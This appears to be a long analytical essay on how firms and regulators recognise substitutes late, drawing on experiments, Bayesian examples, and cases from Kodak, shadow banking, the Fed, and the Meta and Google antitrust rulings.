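Managers can know too little even about competitors in the same business. For *The Value of Competitor Information* (2020), Kim ran a field experiment with the review site Yelp on 3,218 businesses that offered manicures. Canvassers visited every salon on what looked like a normal marketing call. At salons chosen at random, they also asked managers who their main competitors were and what those competitors charged, then gave them a comparison of their price with prices at the nine nearest salons.

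More than 46% of these managers could not name specific competitors or say what those competitors charged, although the information was easy to get. Collecting the nine prices by telephone took less than nine minutes, and most managers passed a competitor on their way to work.

Salons that received the comparison were 17% more likely than the others to change their prices in the following months, and they generally moved them closer to the nearest competitor's. They also got 15% more calls, page views and requests for directions through Yelp. Some of that business probably came from neighbouring salons, so salons as a whole may not have gained.

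In interviews, managers agreed that information about competitors was important but thought they already had it. Kim tested this explanation by offering free competitor information to salons that had not received the comparison. Managers were more likely to sign up if they had to reassess how well they knew their competitors before hearing the offer than if they heard the offer first.

Small salons have no analysts, so the 46% is not an estimate for large companies or regulators. But the reason Kim found could apply to anyone, because people who believe they already know their market see no need to check it. Managers who overlook a price in a nearby shop window are also unlikely to notice a competitor that has no shop.

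Managers also give little thought to how competitors will respond to them. *Reasoning About Competitive Reactions* (Montgomery, Moore and Urbany, 2003) draws on interviews with 101 managers about a recent decision, 57 on prices and 44 on new products. Only 5% of the pricing group, about three people, recalled considering how competitors would react, and 18% mentioned it when they imagined making a similar decision again. MBA students did the interviewing and the managers relied on memory, so the exact figures are not very reliable. An earlier study by Clark and Montgomery, cited in the paper, found that managers had not perceived 79% of their competitors' reactions.

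Montgomery and colleagues later consulted managers and competitive-intelligence experts, who thought that people skip this step more because they expect little benefit from it than because it costs too much. Skipping it can be sensible when predictions about competitors are unreliable, but managers who never make such predictions cannot learn how reliable theirs would be.

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo observed a similar neglect of rivals in the laboratory. In the experiments in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), players decided simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for only a few of them. The highest-ranked entrants shared a prize, and the other entrants lost money. The ranking depended on chance in some rounds and on skill at puzzles or quizzes in others.

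More people entered the game when skill counted, and the excess was greatest in groups who had volunteered after hearing that it would reward knowledge of a subject such as sport. These volunteers seem to have relied on being good at the quiz and forgotten that everyone else had volunteered for the same reason. Don Moore and Daylian Cain later found that too few people enter when the test is hard. Players apparently judge by how easy they find the task and think too little about the other players, which can lead them to enter too rarely as well as too often.

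### How soon could anyone know?

Before blaming managers for being late, it helps to work out how quickly a perfectly attentive and rational person could be sure of the threat. Suppose each month is either good or bad for a magazine's sales. Normally 40% of months are bad, but once readers start moving to a substitute, 60% are. This shift has a 2% chance of starting in any given month and does not reverse. The publisher knows these figures and has just had five bad months in a row.

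The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, and it has two steps each month:

1. Add the chance that the shift has just begun. If the probability so far was *p*, it becomes *p* + 0.02 × (1 − *p*).
2. Turn the result into odds (the probability that the shift has happened divided by the probability that it has not) and multiply by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, because a bad month is one and a half times as likely after the shift as before it.

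In the first month, before any sales figures arrive, the probability is 2%, so the odds are 0.02 ÷ 0.98 = 0.0204. One bad month raises the odds to 0.0306, a probability of about 3%. In the second month, the first step raises the probability from 3.0% to 4.9%, and another bad month raises it to 7.2%.

| Bad months in a row | Probability that the shift has happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 7% |
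| 3 | 13% |
| 4 | 21% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 6 | 41% |
| 7 | 52% |

After five bad months in a row, the publisher can be only about 30% confident that the shift has begun. The shift becomes more likely than not only after seven. Confidence grows slowly because the shift is rare and bad months are common even without it. Without sales figures, the chance that the shift had begun within five months would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, so the run of bad months only triples it.

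A real shift would usually be harder to see than five bad months in a row, since it produces only three bad months in five. If the shift came at the very start and every five months ran bad, good, bad, good, bad, the publisher's confidence that a shift had happened would be about 12% after five months and would not pass 50% until the sixteenth. The publisher could therefore be over a year late without any bias, bad management or narrow definition of the business.

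This excuses a slow change of belief but not necessarily inaction. A 30% chance of losing readers for good is a strong reason to spend a little money finding out where the missing readers went. The answer might be a far clearer signal than sales. If a warning sign appeared in 10% of months before the shift and 90% after it, seeing it two months in a row would raise the publisher's confidence that the shift had happened to 65%.

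### People compared with the formula

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, used balls in place of months to test how closely people follow this reasoning. A computer drew red or blue balls from a bin that was mostly red, but before any draw it might switch permanently to a bin that was mostly blue. After each ball, participants estimated the probability that the switch had happened, and they earned more money for more accurate estimates.

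Each of the 40 participants judged 18 sequences of ten balls. Massey and Wu varied how clearly the two bins differed and how likely the switch was, which gave twelve combinations. One combination, with bins of 60% and 40% and a 2% chance of switching, has the same numbers as the magazine. Participants saw the relevant percentages on the screen throughout.

Participants reacted too little in eleven of the twelve combinations. After a blue ball, the typical participant raised the estimate by about 8 percentage points, when Bayes' rule called for about 16.

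The size of the error followed a pattern that Massey and Wu call system neglect. People respond mainly to the latest signal and too little to how reliable the signals are and how often the system producing them changes. In the combination with the clearest signals and the most frequent switches, participants should have raised their estimates by 23 points after a blue ball, but raised them by 12. In the combination that matches the magazine, they should have raised them by about 6 points, but raised them by 2. Their reactions differed less between the two situations than they should have.

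System neglect can also make people too quick to conclude that something has changed. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which two blue balls in a row justify 17% confidence in one system, and 92% in another, that a change has occurred. Someone who answers 60% both times overreacts in the first case and underreacts in the second. For institutions, this means the worst avoidable delays should come where change is frequent and the evidence is clear, while false alarms are the greater danger where change is rare and the evidence is poor.

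Practice reduced this error only modestly when Li and colleagues gave each of 240 students a single combination for all twenty rounds and told them after every round when the switch had happened. Participants improved in some of the combinations with clear signals and not at all in others. Managers usually have fewer chances to learn, since few live through twenty substitutions and nobody tells them afterwards when each one began.

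Other researchers have found the same pattern in different settings. Li and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen in which people worked with a continuously changing series of numbers. Seifert, Ulu and Guha (2023) extended the work to pricing decisions. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* reports the pattern in 30 participants.

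The experiments leave out the difficulty that theories of substitution emphasise most. Participants knew that a switch was possible, knew what it would look like and saw every ball. A salon owner whose customers have started doing their nails at home sees a few empty appointments but not the nail kits in their bathrooms. Real managers should therefore be slower to notice a change than Massey and Wu's participants, but the experiments don't measure how much slower.

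### Changes too slow to see

Substitutes also tend to arrive gradually, and people are poor at noticing gradual change. In *Change Blindness in the Absence of a Visual Disruption* (2000), Daniel Simons and colleagues showed people pictures in which one feature changed slowly over twelve seconds. Viewers often missed the change even when they were searching for it, although it would have been obvious if it had happened at once.

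Watching a picture for twelve seconds is a poor model of spending ten years in a market. The viewers could not go back to the opening image, whereas a company can compare this year's figures with those from ten years ago. But the comparison helps it notice a substitute only if the figures cover what its customers use instead. A company that has recorded only its own sales can see that they fell, but not where the customers went.

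## Company histories of missed substitutes

Forecasters at Kodak, the American maker of photographic film, predicted more than twenty years ahead that digital cameras would replace film, so the company had much more evidence than its own sales figures. Business writers still usually cite Kodak as the company that missed digital photography.

### Kodak

Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, traced half a century of the company's decisions through annual reports, speeches, technical documents and interviews with 27 former insiders. As early as 1978, Kodak's forecasters expected digital photography to replace film in the 2000s. Digital cameras matched film cameras in volume in 2002. If an internal forecast counts as an acknowledgement on record, and the lag is measured from when digital cameras reached half the market, Kodak's recognition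 lag was minus 24 years.

In 1975 a Kodak engineer, Steve Sasson, built the first portable digital camera. The company patented it but did not sell it, because managers doubted that customers wanted to look at photographs on a television and thought the pictures too coarse and the camera too expensive. Like the oil companies' pipeline men, Sasson failed to persuade his employer, but the managers' objections remained valid for about twenty years. Sony showed a prototype electronic camera in 1981, and the finished model cost $4,000 when it reached the United States in 1987. Most film cameras then in use cost less than $50 and took far sharper pictures.

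From the early 1980s, Kodak put a third of its research budget into digital technology and tried one product after another without waiting for prices to fall.

| Date | What Kodak did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–87 | Built the first image sensor with more than a million pixels and put it in an industrial camera | The camera cost at least $11,500 and stayed in a niche |
| 1991 | Launched the first digital single-lens reflex camera, for professionals | 974 sold by 1994 |
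| 1992 | Launched the Photo CD, which stored film photographs as digital files | Few consumers wanted it |
| 1994 | Supplied Apple with a $749 digital camera | Apple sold 40,000 and dropped it within a few years |
| 1996 | Launched a new film format with some digital features, with four Japanese companies | Camera sales in 1997 were less than half the expected eight million |
| 1997 | Expected to break even on digital products | Lost $440 million on them |
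| 2004–05 | Led the American market for digital cameras | Profits were too small to replace those from film |

Meanwhile, film kept growing and stayed very profitable until the late 1990s. Vinokurova and Kapoor call this an "illusion of resilience", in which an old technology seems to thrive because the new one is late. Every digital venture looked like a poor investment compared with film, so managers kept dropping one plan for another. In 1993 the board dismissed the chief executive, partly because a drug company that Kodak had bought for $5.1 billion was not paying off. A later article, *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025), questions whether a company can renew itself if it demands high returns from markets that nobody can yet predict.

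None of the four kinds of failure describes Kodak's history. People at the company recognized digital photography as a substitute for film, predicted roughly when it would take over and spent heavily on it, but Kodak still went bankrupt in 2012.

Former managers have a reason to remember themselves as far-sighted, so Vinokurova and Kapoor checked the interviews against documents from the time. They did find one episode of the more familiar kind, in the 1970s, when Kodak built a copier that alarmed Xerox but declined to create the national sales and service force the copier needed. This was partly because Kodak was used to selling through dealers, while copier companies rented out machines and charged by the copy.

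Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, puts more weight on costs. In *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (MIT Sloan Management Review), he writes that Kodak's factories needed huge volumes to cover their overheads. For a while, film for cinema prints covered a large part of them. When cinemas switched to digital projection, Kodak could not cut costs as fast as its sales fell, and a better forecast would not have made the factories smaller.

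### Polaroid and the newspapers

Polaroid, which made instant cameras, had a working prototype of a high-resolution digital camera by 1992, but it did not put one on sale until 1996, and it went bankrupt in 2001. In *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, a detailed study of the company, Tripsas and Gavetti (2000) argue that managers' beliefs steered its search for new skills. Polaroid had grown rich by selling cheap cameras and expensive film. Its senior managers willingly paid for digital research but were reluctant to launch a product that didn't use film. They knew that digital imaging was coming but misjudged what kind of business it would be.

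Newspapers took the web seriously from early on. Clark Gilbert's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005) examines how American publishers responded. ESCP Business School's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* summarises its main distinction, between resource rigidity (failing to change where the money goes) and routine rigidity (failing to change how the organisation uses it).

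Gilbert found that newspaper publishers who felt threatened quickly funded websites, but also tightened control and experimented less, so many of the sites reproduced the printed paper. Publishers who kept the web business separate from the paper were freer to try something else. Meanwhile, classified advertising, which had paid for much of the reporting, moved to websites that carried no news. General worry about AI could have the same mixed effect. For example, a publisher losing readers to AI answers might buy a chatbot for its own site and change nothing else.

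### The replacement effect

Some incumbents see a substitute clearly and could make it themselves, but still wait. One reason, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962, is that a new product is worth less to an incumbent than to a newcomer because it replaces some of the profit the incumbent already makes. Economists call this the replacement effect.

Suppose a company earns £10 million a year from paper maps. A navigation app would bring in £6 million a year, cost £3 million a year to run and reduce paper map profits by £4 million. There is room for only one app. A newcomer would make 6 − 3 = £3 million a year, so it has good reason to go ahead. The map company's choice depends on what it expects the newcomer to do.

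| | Map company does nothing | Map company launches the app |
|---|---|---|
| No newcomer is coming | £10 million | 10 − 4 + 6 − 3 = £9 million |
| A newcomer will launch unless the company does so first | 10 − 4 = £6 million | £9 million |

Launching the app costs the company £1 million a year if no newcomer is coming and saves it £3 million if one is. If the company puts the chance of a newcomer at *p*, doing nothing is worth £(10 − 4*p*) million on average, and launching is worth £9 million. Launching therefore pays only if *p* is above 25%. A manager who puts the chance at 20% can understand the app fully and still be right not to launch it.

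Launching first is worth less if it does not keep others out. If a newcomer enters anyway and the two companies split the £6 million, the map company earns 10 − 4 + 3 − 3 = £6 million by launching, the same as by doing nothing.

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured the effect in hard disk drives from 1981 to 1998, the industry from which Christensen developed his theory. Drive makers moved through a series of smaller disk sizes. An earlier version of the study, Igami (2013), reports that only about half of the established makers moved to a new size, and that those that did were roughly two years behind the newcomers. The established makers knew about the new sizes, because the industry widely shared its plans for future products.

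Igami modeled companies that look ahead and decide each year whether to enter the market, leave it, keep making the old drive size or add the new one. The model used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers swapped one size for the other, and the companies' actual choices to estimate what switching cost them. Igami then reran it with companies that ignored lost sales of their older drives. The comparison suggests that fear of losing those sales explains at least 57% of the gap between incumbents and newcomers in adopting the new size. Incumbents held back even though they could switch more cheaply than newcomers and had a strong motive to move before their rivals.

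This is the clearest evidence that some incumbents are late on purpose. But it comes from one industry, and the model assumes that every company knew the substitute was coming, so it cannot show how often companies fail to notice one.

### Seventy-seven cases

Christensen blamed the incumbents' delay on managers who listened to their best customers. For *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked about 80 experts to judge 77 cases from two of Christensen's books against four conditions of the theory. Most of the experts were academics or had written industry histories.

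| Condition | Cases that met it |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their product | 53 |
| They improved it beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| They were able to respond but failed to | 47 |
| They lost a substantial share of the market | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

Only seven of the 77 cases (9%) fitted the whole theory. If the conditions were independent, about four or five cases would have met all of them by chance (53/77 × 17/77 × 47/77 × 48/77 is about 5.8%), so seven is not many more than expected.

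Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) remarks that the test takes the theory very literally. A looser reading would include more cases, especially if it dropped the condition about improving a product too far, which only 17 cases met. That condition matters little to whether companies notice a substitute.

The 30 cases in which the experts thought the incumbent could not have responded matter much more. Post offices had little control over their prices or working practices and none of the skills needed to run an email service. American airlines could not compete freely on price until 1978. Recognizing the threat earlier would only have given such incumbents more time to prepare.

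A few cases do look like the wholesale grocers' mistake about supermarkets. One expert told King and Baatartogtokh that upmarket bookshops had at first dismissed the threat from chain stores in shopping malls. Another said that offset printers had doubted digital printing would ever be fast or good enough.

### What case histories leave out

Christensen and his co-author picked the 77 cases to illustrate their theory, and King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, points out that a sample chosen this way favours the theory. Other company histories can have the same problem. Suppose 200 companies each face a different new product, and one product in ten turns out to be a serious threat. If 160 companies ignore theirs, about 16 will lose their business and become textbook examples of companies that missed a threat. The other 144 ignored a product that came to nothing, and nobody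 writes about them, so a reader of the textbooks would conclude that ignoring new products is usually fatal.

Warnings also look clearer once people know the ending. In an experiment that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about a little-known nineteenth-century war. Those who were told how it ended rated that ending as having been more likely than other readers did, even when Fischhoff asked them to ignore what they had been told.

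Kodak's 1978 forecast looks like an obvious warning today, but an employee in 1990 had reason to see it differently. Observers had greeted Sony's 1981 prototype as the start of the digital age in amateur photography, but Sony had since turned from amateurs to business users, and film was selling well. The experts in the 77-case study had the same problem of hindsight, since they knew how each case had turned out.

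The best protection is to read what people wrote at the time, as Vinokurova and Kapoor did, and to include threats that failed. Christensen himself warned of some of these. For example, he and Joseph Bower warned that disk-drive makers were ignoring a new 1.8-inch drive just as earlier makers had ignored earlier sizes. When Gary Marks, a marketing executive at the drive maker Conner Peripherals, disagreed in public, they replied that this was "exactly the mistake we warn against". By 2015 nobody made 1.8-inch drives, and the larger sizes Marks had defended dominated the industry.

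In 2003 Christensen and Michael Raynor predicted that ultrasound would displace radiation-based medical imaging. Other scanners improved so quickly that ultrasound stayed in specialised uses such as prenatal care. Incumbents kept their market share in 29 of the 77 cases, sometimes because the newcomer helped them, as credit scoring helped banks that lent to businesses.

### A rival that survived

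Fujifilm, Kodak's main competitor in film, also faced the shift to digital photography. Like Kodak, it developed digital cameras, and it spent a similar share of its sales on research. But it also used its skill with chemicals and thin films to make other products, such as coatings for flat-panel displays. King put its annual revenue at $21 billion in 2017, of which digital cameras made up about 5%.

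Kodak also hoped to turn its chemicals into medicines, and bought a drug company in 1988 partly for that purpose. By the end of 1994 it had given up both that company and its chemicals division to concentrate on photography. Kodak therefore committed itself more fully to digital photography than Fujifilm did, and suffered more for it. Digital photography was a small business with narrow margins because there was no consumable like film to sell again and again.

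Two companies are too few to prove that diversifying works, but the comparison weakens the common view that a company survives by recognising a substitute early and then competing to lead the new market. Fujifilm's managers also had to work out what else their staff and factories could do, which they could not have learned by studying digital cameras.

### AI in annual reports

Many American companies now publish warnings about AI. Each year, listed companies must describe their most significant risks in a Form 10-K, a report filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets.

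*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Among S&P 500 companies, The Conference Board (2025) found a rise from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Autonomy's *Their capital at risk* (2025) compared each S&P 500 company's latest report with the one before and found that 380 had added or expanded a warning about AI.

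These figures show that companies are aware of AI, but few of the warnings describe a substitute. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues closely read the AI passages in 50 companies' reports. An average of eight sentences per report concerned competition, compared with eleven on legal risks. Most of the competition sentences expressed a fear of falling behind others in using AI or of having to invest too much to keep up. Some companies mentioned losing market share to new AI competitors, but the study does not count them. The two coders agreed least on the competition category, at 82%, so its boundaries are rather loose.

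Other reviews disagree about how prominent competition is. CIO Dive ranks it third among the AI risks that companies cite, after cybersecurity and regulation, while Fortune (2025) mentions it only in passing. CIO Dive's example is the retailer Costco, which warned that some competitors had more money and better technology and might adopt AI faster. This is the producer's view again, because Costco was worried about other shops using AI.

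The wording of a 10-K is also a poor guide to what managers believe. Companies can be sued for leaving out a serious risk, while adding a vague sentence about AI does them no harm. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found standard phrases in every group of companies they read. Filings can also understate managers' concern. Kodak barely changed the description of its business in its annual filings between 1971 and 1993, although during those years it forecast the replacement of film and spent heavily on digital research.

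A usable acknowledgement names the substitute and the function it is taking over. The homework-help company Chegg did this on 1 May 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when it told investors that students' interest in the chatbot was slowing its growth in new customers. Chegg's shares lost nearly half their value the next day, which gives other managers a good reason to stay vague. In October 2025 Chegg announced that it would cut 45% of its staff.

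## Regulators' records on substitutes outside their remit

Regulators have less freedom than Chegg's managers, who could name any competitor they liked, because statutes specify which firms must report to a regulator and what figures those firms must supply. The Interstate Commerce Commission collected returns from the railways, but truckers did not have to file any until 1935. A law that requires notice of mass layoffs leaves the same kind of gap, since employers report the people they dismiss but not the people they decide not to hire.

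Officials may know about a substitute even when their figures omit it, because they also read newspapers and talk to the industry. They can also ask legislators for new powers. When they respond late, they may have missed the substitute, lacked the legal power to act, or given way to lobbying. The post-mortems of the 2008 financial crisis contain the fullest evidence on which of these causes was responsible.

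### Banking without banks

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends the money out for years. If all the depositors want their money at once, the bank cannot call in its loans fast enough to pay them. Governments therefore insure deposits and lend to banks in trouble. In return, they supervise banks and make them hold capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses.

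Before 2008, American finance had developed another way to do the same job. Suppose a company has $50 million to keep safe for a few weeks. It puts the cash into a money market fund. The fund lends it overnight to an investment bank, which hands over mortgage securities as collateral and promises to buy them back the next day, in a deal called a repo. The money finances loans that a mortgage lender made to house buyers. The buyers get long-term loans, the company can withdraw its cash the next day, and no deposit-taking bank is involved.

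Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) from 2006 to 2014, used the term "shadow banking" for the institutions and markets that together do banks' traditional work outside the regulated system or only loosely tied to it. His *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response* (2012) explains that firms built it partly to avoid capital rules. The law also pushed customers towards it, because banks could not pay interest on business checking accounts and deposit insurance covered only fairly small sums. According to the New York Fed's *Assessing the Shadow Banking System* (2013), shadow banks had nearly $22 trillion of liabilities in June 2007, against about $14 trillion for traditional banks. The substitute therefore had about 61% of the total.

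Investors and regulators believed that collateral and credit ratings protected shadow banks from runs as well as deposit insurance protected ordinary banks. When lenders began to doubt the collateral, they refused to renew their overnight loans, and borrowers had to sell assets while prices were falling.

Bernanke thinks that gaps in the law made the danger harder to recognise, because lightly regulated firms did not have to report data that would have revealed their risks. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervised the largest investment banks only under a voluntary scheme. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found in 2011 that the New York Fed was still asking about Lehman Brothers' more than 900,000 derivatives contracts a month before the firm collapsed.

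Regulators knew that a second banking system had developed alongside the traditional one. In its chapter on shadow banking, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reports that they thought the two systems together were safer and more dynamic than traditional banking alone. Alan Greenspan, Bernanke's predecessor as Federal Reserve chairman, hoped that private forces would "gradually displace many cumbersome, increasingly ineffective government structures". Wholesale grocers made a similar mistake when they saw supermarkets and judged them harmless.

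This shows a limit of recognition lag as a measure. Regulators could have acknowledged early that shadow banks were taking over much of banking and still have missed that customers had lost their protection. An incumbent needs to know where its customers went, but a regulator also needs to know whether they are still protected. The loss of protection makes shadow banking a case of institutional drift as well as substitution.

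### The Fed's transcripts

The Fed publishes transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee, the group that sets American interest rates, after about five years. They record what officials said before they knew how events would turn out, so they largely avoid hindsight. Golub, Kaya and Reay (2015), in *What Were They Thinking?*, counted key terms in every meeting from 2003 to 2007. Words related to inflation usually appeared hundreds of times per meeting. Terms for subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) and the new derivatives hardly appeared until 2007.

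Some members did raise the subject. In June 2005 Susan Bies, a Fed governor, pointed out that private firms were turning many of the riskier new mortgages into securities. She asked whether supervisors could fault a bank for making such loans if it then sold them and passed on the risk. Her question is an example of how the limits of regulators' remit shape what they look at. Once a bank had sold a loan, its books looked healthier and the supervisor had less to object to, although the loan was as risky as before. By the end of the meeting Bies was "not overly concerned", because banks had record profits and capital.

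When the committee discussed housing again in December 2006, Bernanke described an economy on two tracks and noted that even if the troubled part did badly, it was only about 15% of the whole. That was a reasonable way to estimate lost output, but it left out the securities that connected house prices to banks around the world.

The committee had also had an earlier warning. In September 1998 the Fed arranged a rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous hidden borrowing. One governor, Lawrence Meyer, complained of getting calls from "reporters who knew more about LTCM than I did". Golub and colleagues found that the committee mentioned the fund only twice in its meetings between 1999 and 2006, both times in passing. Only 12 of 14,253 Fed documents from 1998 to 2008 mentioned it.

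*Seeing Like the Fed* (Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz, 2017) attributes the Federal Reserve's failure to see the 2008 financial crisis to the way committee members understood the economy. They relied mainly on macroeconomic theory, which deals in totals such as output, employment and inflation. This gave them no ready way to connect foreclosures, mortgage-backed securities and the threat to the wider economy. They also tended to interpret uncomfortable facts favourably and treat anomalies as normal. An earlier version of the study, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It found that the committee discussed each part of the crisis as a separate subject and never connected them. Even after Lehman failed on 15 September 2008, members showed surprisingly little recognition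 that a meltdown was under way.

This resembles the filters that Henderson and Clark found among engineers, with an economic model in place of a product design. The word counts are limited evidence, though, because a committee that meets to set interest rates will talk mostly about inflation and growth, whatever its members know about mortgages. They would be stronger evidence if the Fed's bank supervisors had left similar transcripts with equally few mentions of mortgages.

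Golub and colleagues tested four explanations and settled on a combination. They found no evidence that the financial industry had captured the Fed through bribes or promises of jobs, though they admit that public documents would be unlikely to record either. They concluded that belief in free markets and reliance on abstract models both mattered, but put particular weight on routine. The committee was organised to manage inflation and expected to deal with a bubble after it burst, so warnings dropped off the agenda. Ocasio's theory predicts this pattern of stray remarks and no agenda item.

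### Power and pressure

Bernanke and the Commission differ on how far the law excuses regulators. Bernanke lists serious gaps in the statutes but concedes that officials, including the Fed's, did not use the powers they had forcefully enough. Because he had an interest in blaming the statutes, his concession is the stronger evidence. The Commission's majority held that regulators had "ample power in many arenas". It found that the Fed, which alone could have set prudent standards for mortgage lending, did not do so, and that officials who lacked authority could have asked for it. Three dissenting members, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, rejected any explanation that rested on a single cause and called the shadow banking sector "ambiguously defined".

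The financial industry also resisted change. The Commission found that the sector reported spending $2.7 billion on federal lobbying between 1999 and 2008. Finance & Development's *Making Friends* (2011) describes how two large mortgage lenders, Ameriquest and Countrywide, fought laws against predatory lending in Georgia and New Jersey, and reports a strong connection between the industry's lobbying and legislation that favoured it. This correlation cannot show that lobbying changed votes, since lobbyists may concentrate on legislators who already agree with them. But state legislators, at least, had seen the danger clearly enough to propose laws, so the obstacle there was industry resistance.

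Regulators can monitor firms they have no power to supervise, as the years after the financial crisis show. In 2013, Associated Press' *Bernanke Says Fed Increasing Financial Monitoring* reported that the Fed now monitored shadow banks as well as banks. Congress had also created a council of regulators that could place individual nonbank firms under the Fed's supervision. The council did this with AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. MetLife got the decision overturned in court in 2016, and by October 2018 the council had released the other three. Officials continued to monitor the wider financial system after most of this added supervision had ended.

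### How competition authorities define a market

Competition law looks better suited to catching substitutes, because its enforcers have to ask what buyers would use instead. They usually use the hypothetical monopolist test, in which they imagine that one company controls a group of products and raises the price slightly, typically by 5%. If the increase would lose money because too many buyers would switch, the group is too narrow, so officials add the closest substitute and repeat the test.

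Suppose a town's taxis carry 1,000 passengers a day at £10 a ride, and each ride costs £6 to provide, for a daily profit of £4,000. A single owner of all the taxis raises the fare to £10.50, which increases the profit on each ride to £4.50. Total profit stays the same if about 889 passengers remain (4,000 ÷ 4.50). If 60 leave, profit rises to £4,230, and taxis are a market of their own. If 150 switch to a ride-hailing app, profit falls to £3,825, and the app belongs in the market too. The share of customers the owner can lose before profit falls is X ÷ (X + M), where X is the price rise and M is the profit margin, both as shares of the original price. Here that is 0.05 ÷ 0.45, or 11%.

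The test can also make too many products look like substitutes. If the owner has already used a monopoly to push the fare up to £20, another small rise will lead many of the remaining passengers to take the bus or walk. Buses would then seem to be in the market, though at a competitive fare few passengers would consider them. Economists call this the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case in which the US Supreme Court decided that the maker of cellophane competed with makers of other wrapping materials.

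The 5% price-increase test does not work for free products, because 5% of zero is zero. It also measures what buyers would do today, so it provides little information about indirect competitors.

### Facebook and Instagram

Facebook agreed to buy the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012. That June, a spokesman for the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), then Britain's merger authority, told the legal news service Out-Law that it was considering whether Instagram "has the potential to become a straight competitor to Facebook". The OFT cleared the deal on 14 August. Instagram had no revenue, other photo apps seemed to compete with it, and the OFT did not think it especially well placed to challenge Facebook in the short run. A week later the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 5–0 to close its own inquiry, according to Computer Weekly's *Facebook gets green light for Instagram acquisition*.

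The OFT's successor, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), later commissioned the consultancy Lear to review such decisions. In *Ex-post Assessment of Merger Control Decisions in Digital Markets*, Argentesi, Buccirossi and colleagues (2019) examined several clearances, including Facebook's purchase of Instagram and Google's of the navigation app Waze. They found that in both of these cases the OFT had paid too little attention to advertisers, who pay for the services that users get free. Simmons & Simmons' *CMA publishes digital merger retrospective and calls for views* stresses that the reviewers thought the faults were visible only with hindsight. Slaughter and May's *CMA invites views on digital mergers while French shelve plans* notes that the review did not identify clear harm to competition and pointed to some benefits.

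Andrea Coscelli, the CMA's chief executive, was harsher. PYMNTS reports that he called the Instagram deal an example of "merger control gone wrong" because it gave Facebook an unforeseen advantage and let it offset declines on its own platform. He and the reviewers may both be right, since nobody can observe what an independent Instagram would have become, and some of its later success may have come from Facebook's money and engineers.

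The deeper difficulty is that many firms are bought before there is much evidence on who would switch to what. In an academic version of the review, Argentesi and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the firms bought by the big technology companies they studied were four years old or younger. An authority that acts without this evidence will block many harmless deals, but by the time it has the evidence it can no longer stop the purchase. In 2012 the OFT asked the right question and had the power to act on the answer, but it could not answer the question with the usual tests.

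### Substitutes in court

In December 2020 the FTC sued to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and, in 2014, the messaging app WhatsApp. It argued that Facebook, now called Meta, had a monopoly in "personal social networking", a market it said contained Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. On 18 November 2025, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the market also included TikTok and YouTube, where people mostly watch videos by strangers, and that Meta had no monopoly in it.

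The FTC had grouped the apps as services for keeping up with friends, but people's use of them had changed. Americans now spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at friends' posts. They spent most of the rest watching videos that an algorithm had picked. TikTok had reached the United States in 2018 and had over 170 million monthly American users by the start of 2025.

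Because the apps are free, Boasberg could not use small price rises to test for substitutes, so he looked at what people did when an app became unavailable or less attractive. The evidence covered a 2021 outage of Meta's apps, India's ban on TikTok, TikTok's brief shutdown in the United States, and an experiment with payments. He concluded that people treated TikTok and YouTube as alternatives to Meta's apps, and that TikTok alone would have been enough to defeat the FTC's case, as quoted in Steptoe's *Musings on Meta*.

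Boasberg did not decide whether Meta had a monopoly in 2012. Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) explains that the statute the FTC used lets a court stop only conduct that is breaking the law or is about to. The FTC took eight years to sue over Instagram, and the case took nearly five more. By then a substitute had changed the market, and the FTC's delay had left its case vulnerable to that change.

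Meta had recognised TikTok as a substitute by August 2020, when it added its own short videos, Reels, to Instagram, four months before the FTC sued. A company accused of monopoly has good reason to name substitutes, because a wider market makes its share smaller. Admitting to a substitute cost Chegg half its value, but it would have helped Meta in court. A company's acknowledgement of a substitute in a legal defence is therefore weak evidence of what its managers believe, although a costly redesign of its product is strong evidence.

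The US government's trial against Google for monopolising web search began in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law. In his September 2025 decision on remedies, he wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case. No witness at the first trial had described it as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing made it a central issue. Mehta found that tens of millions of people were using chatbots to find information they used to look for through search, although chatbots were not yet close to replacing search engines.

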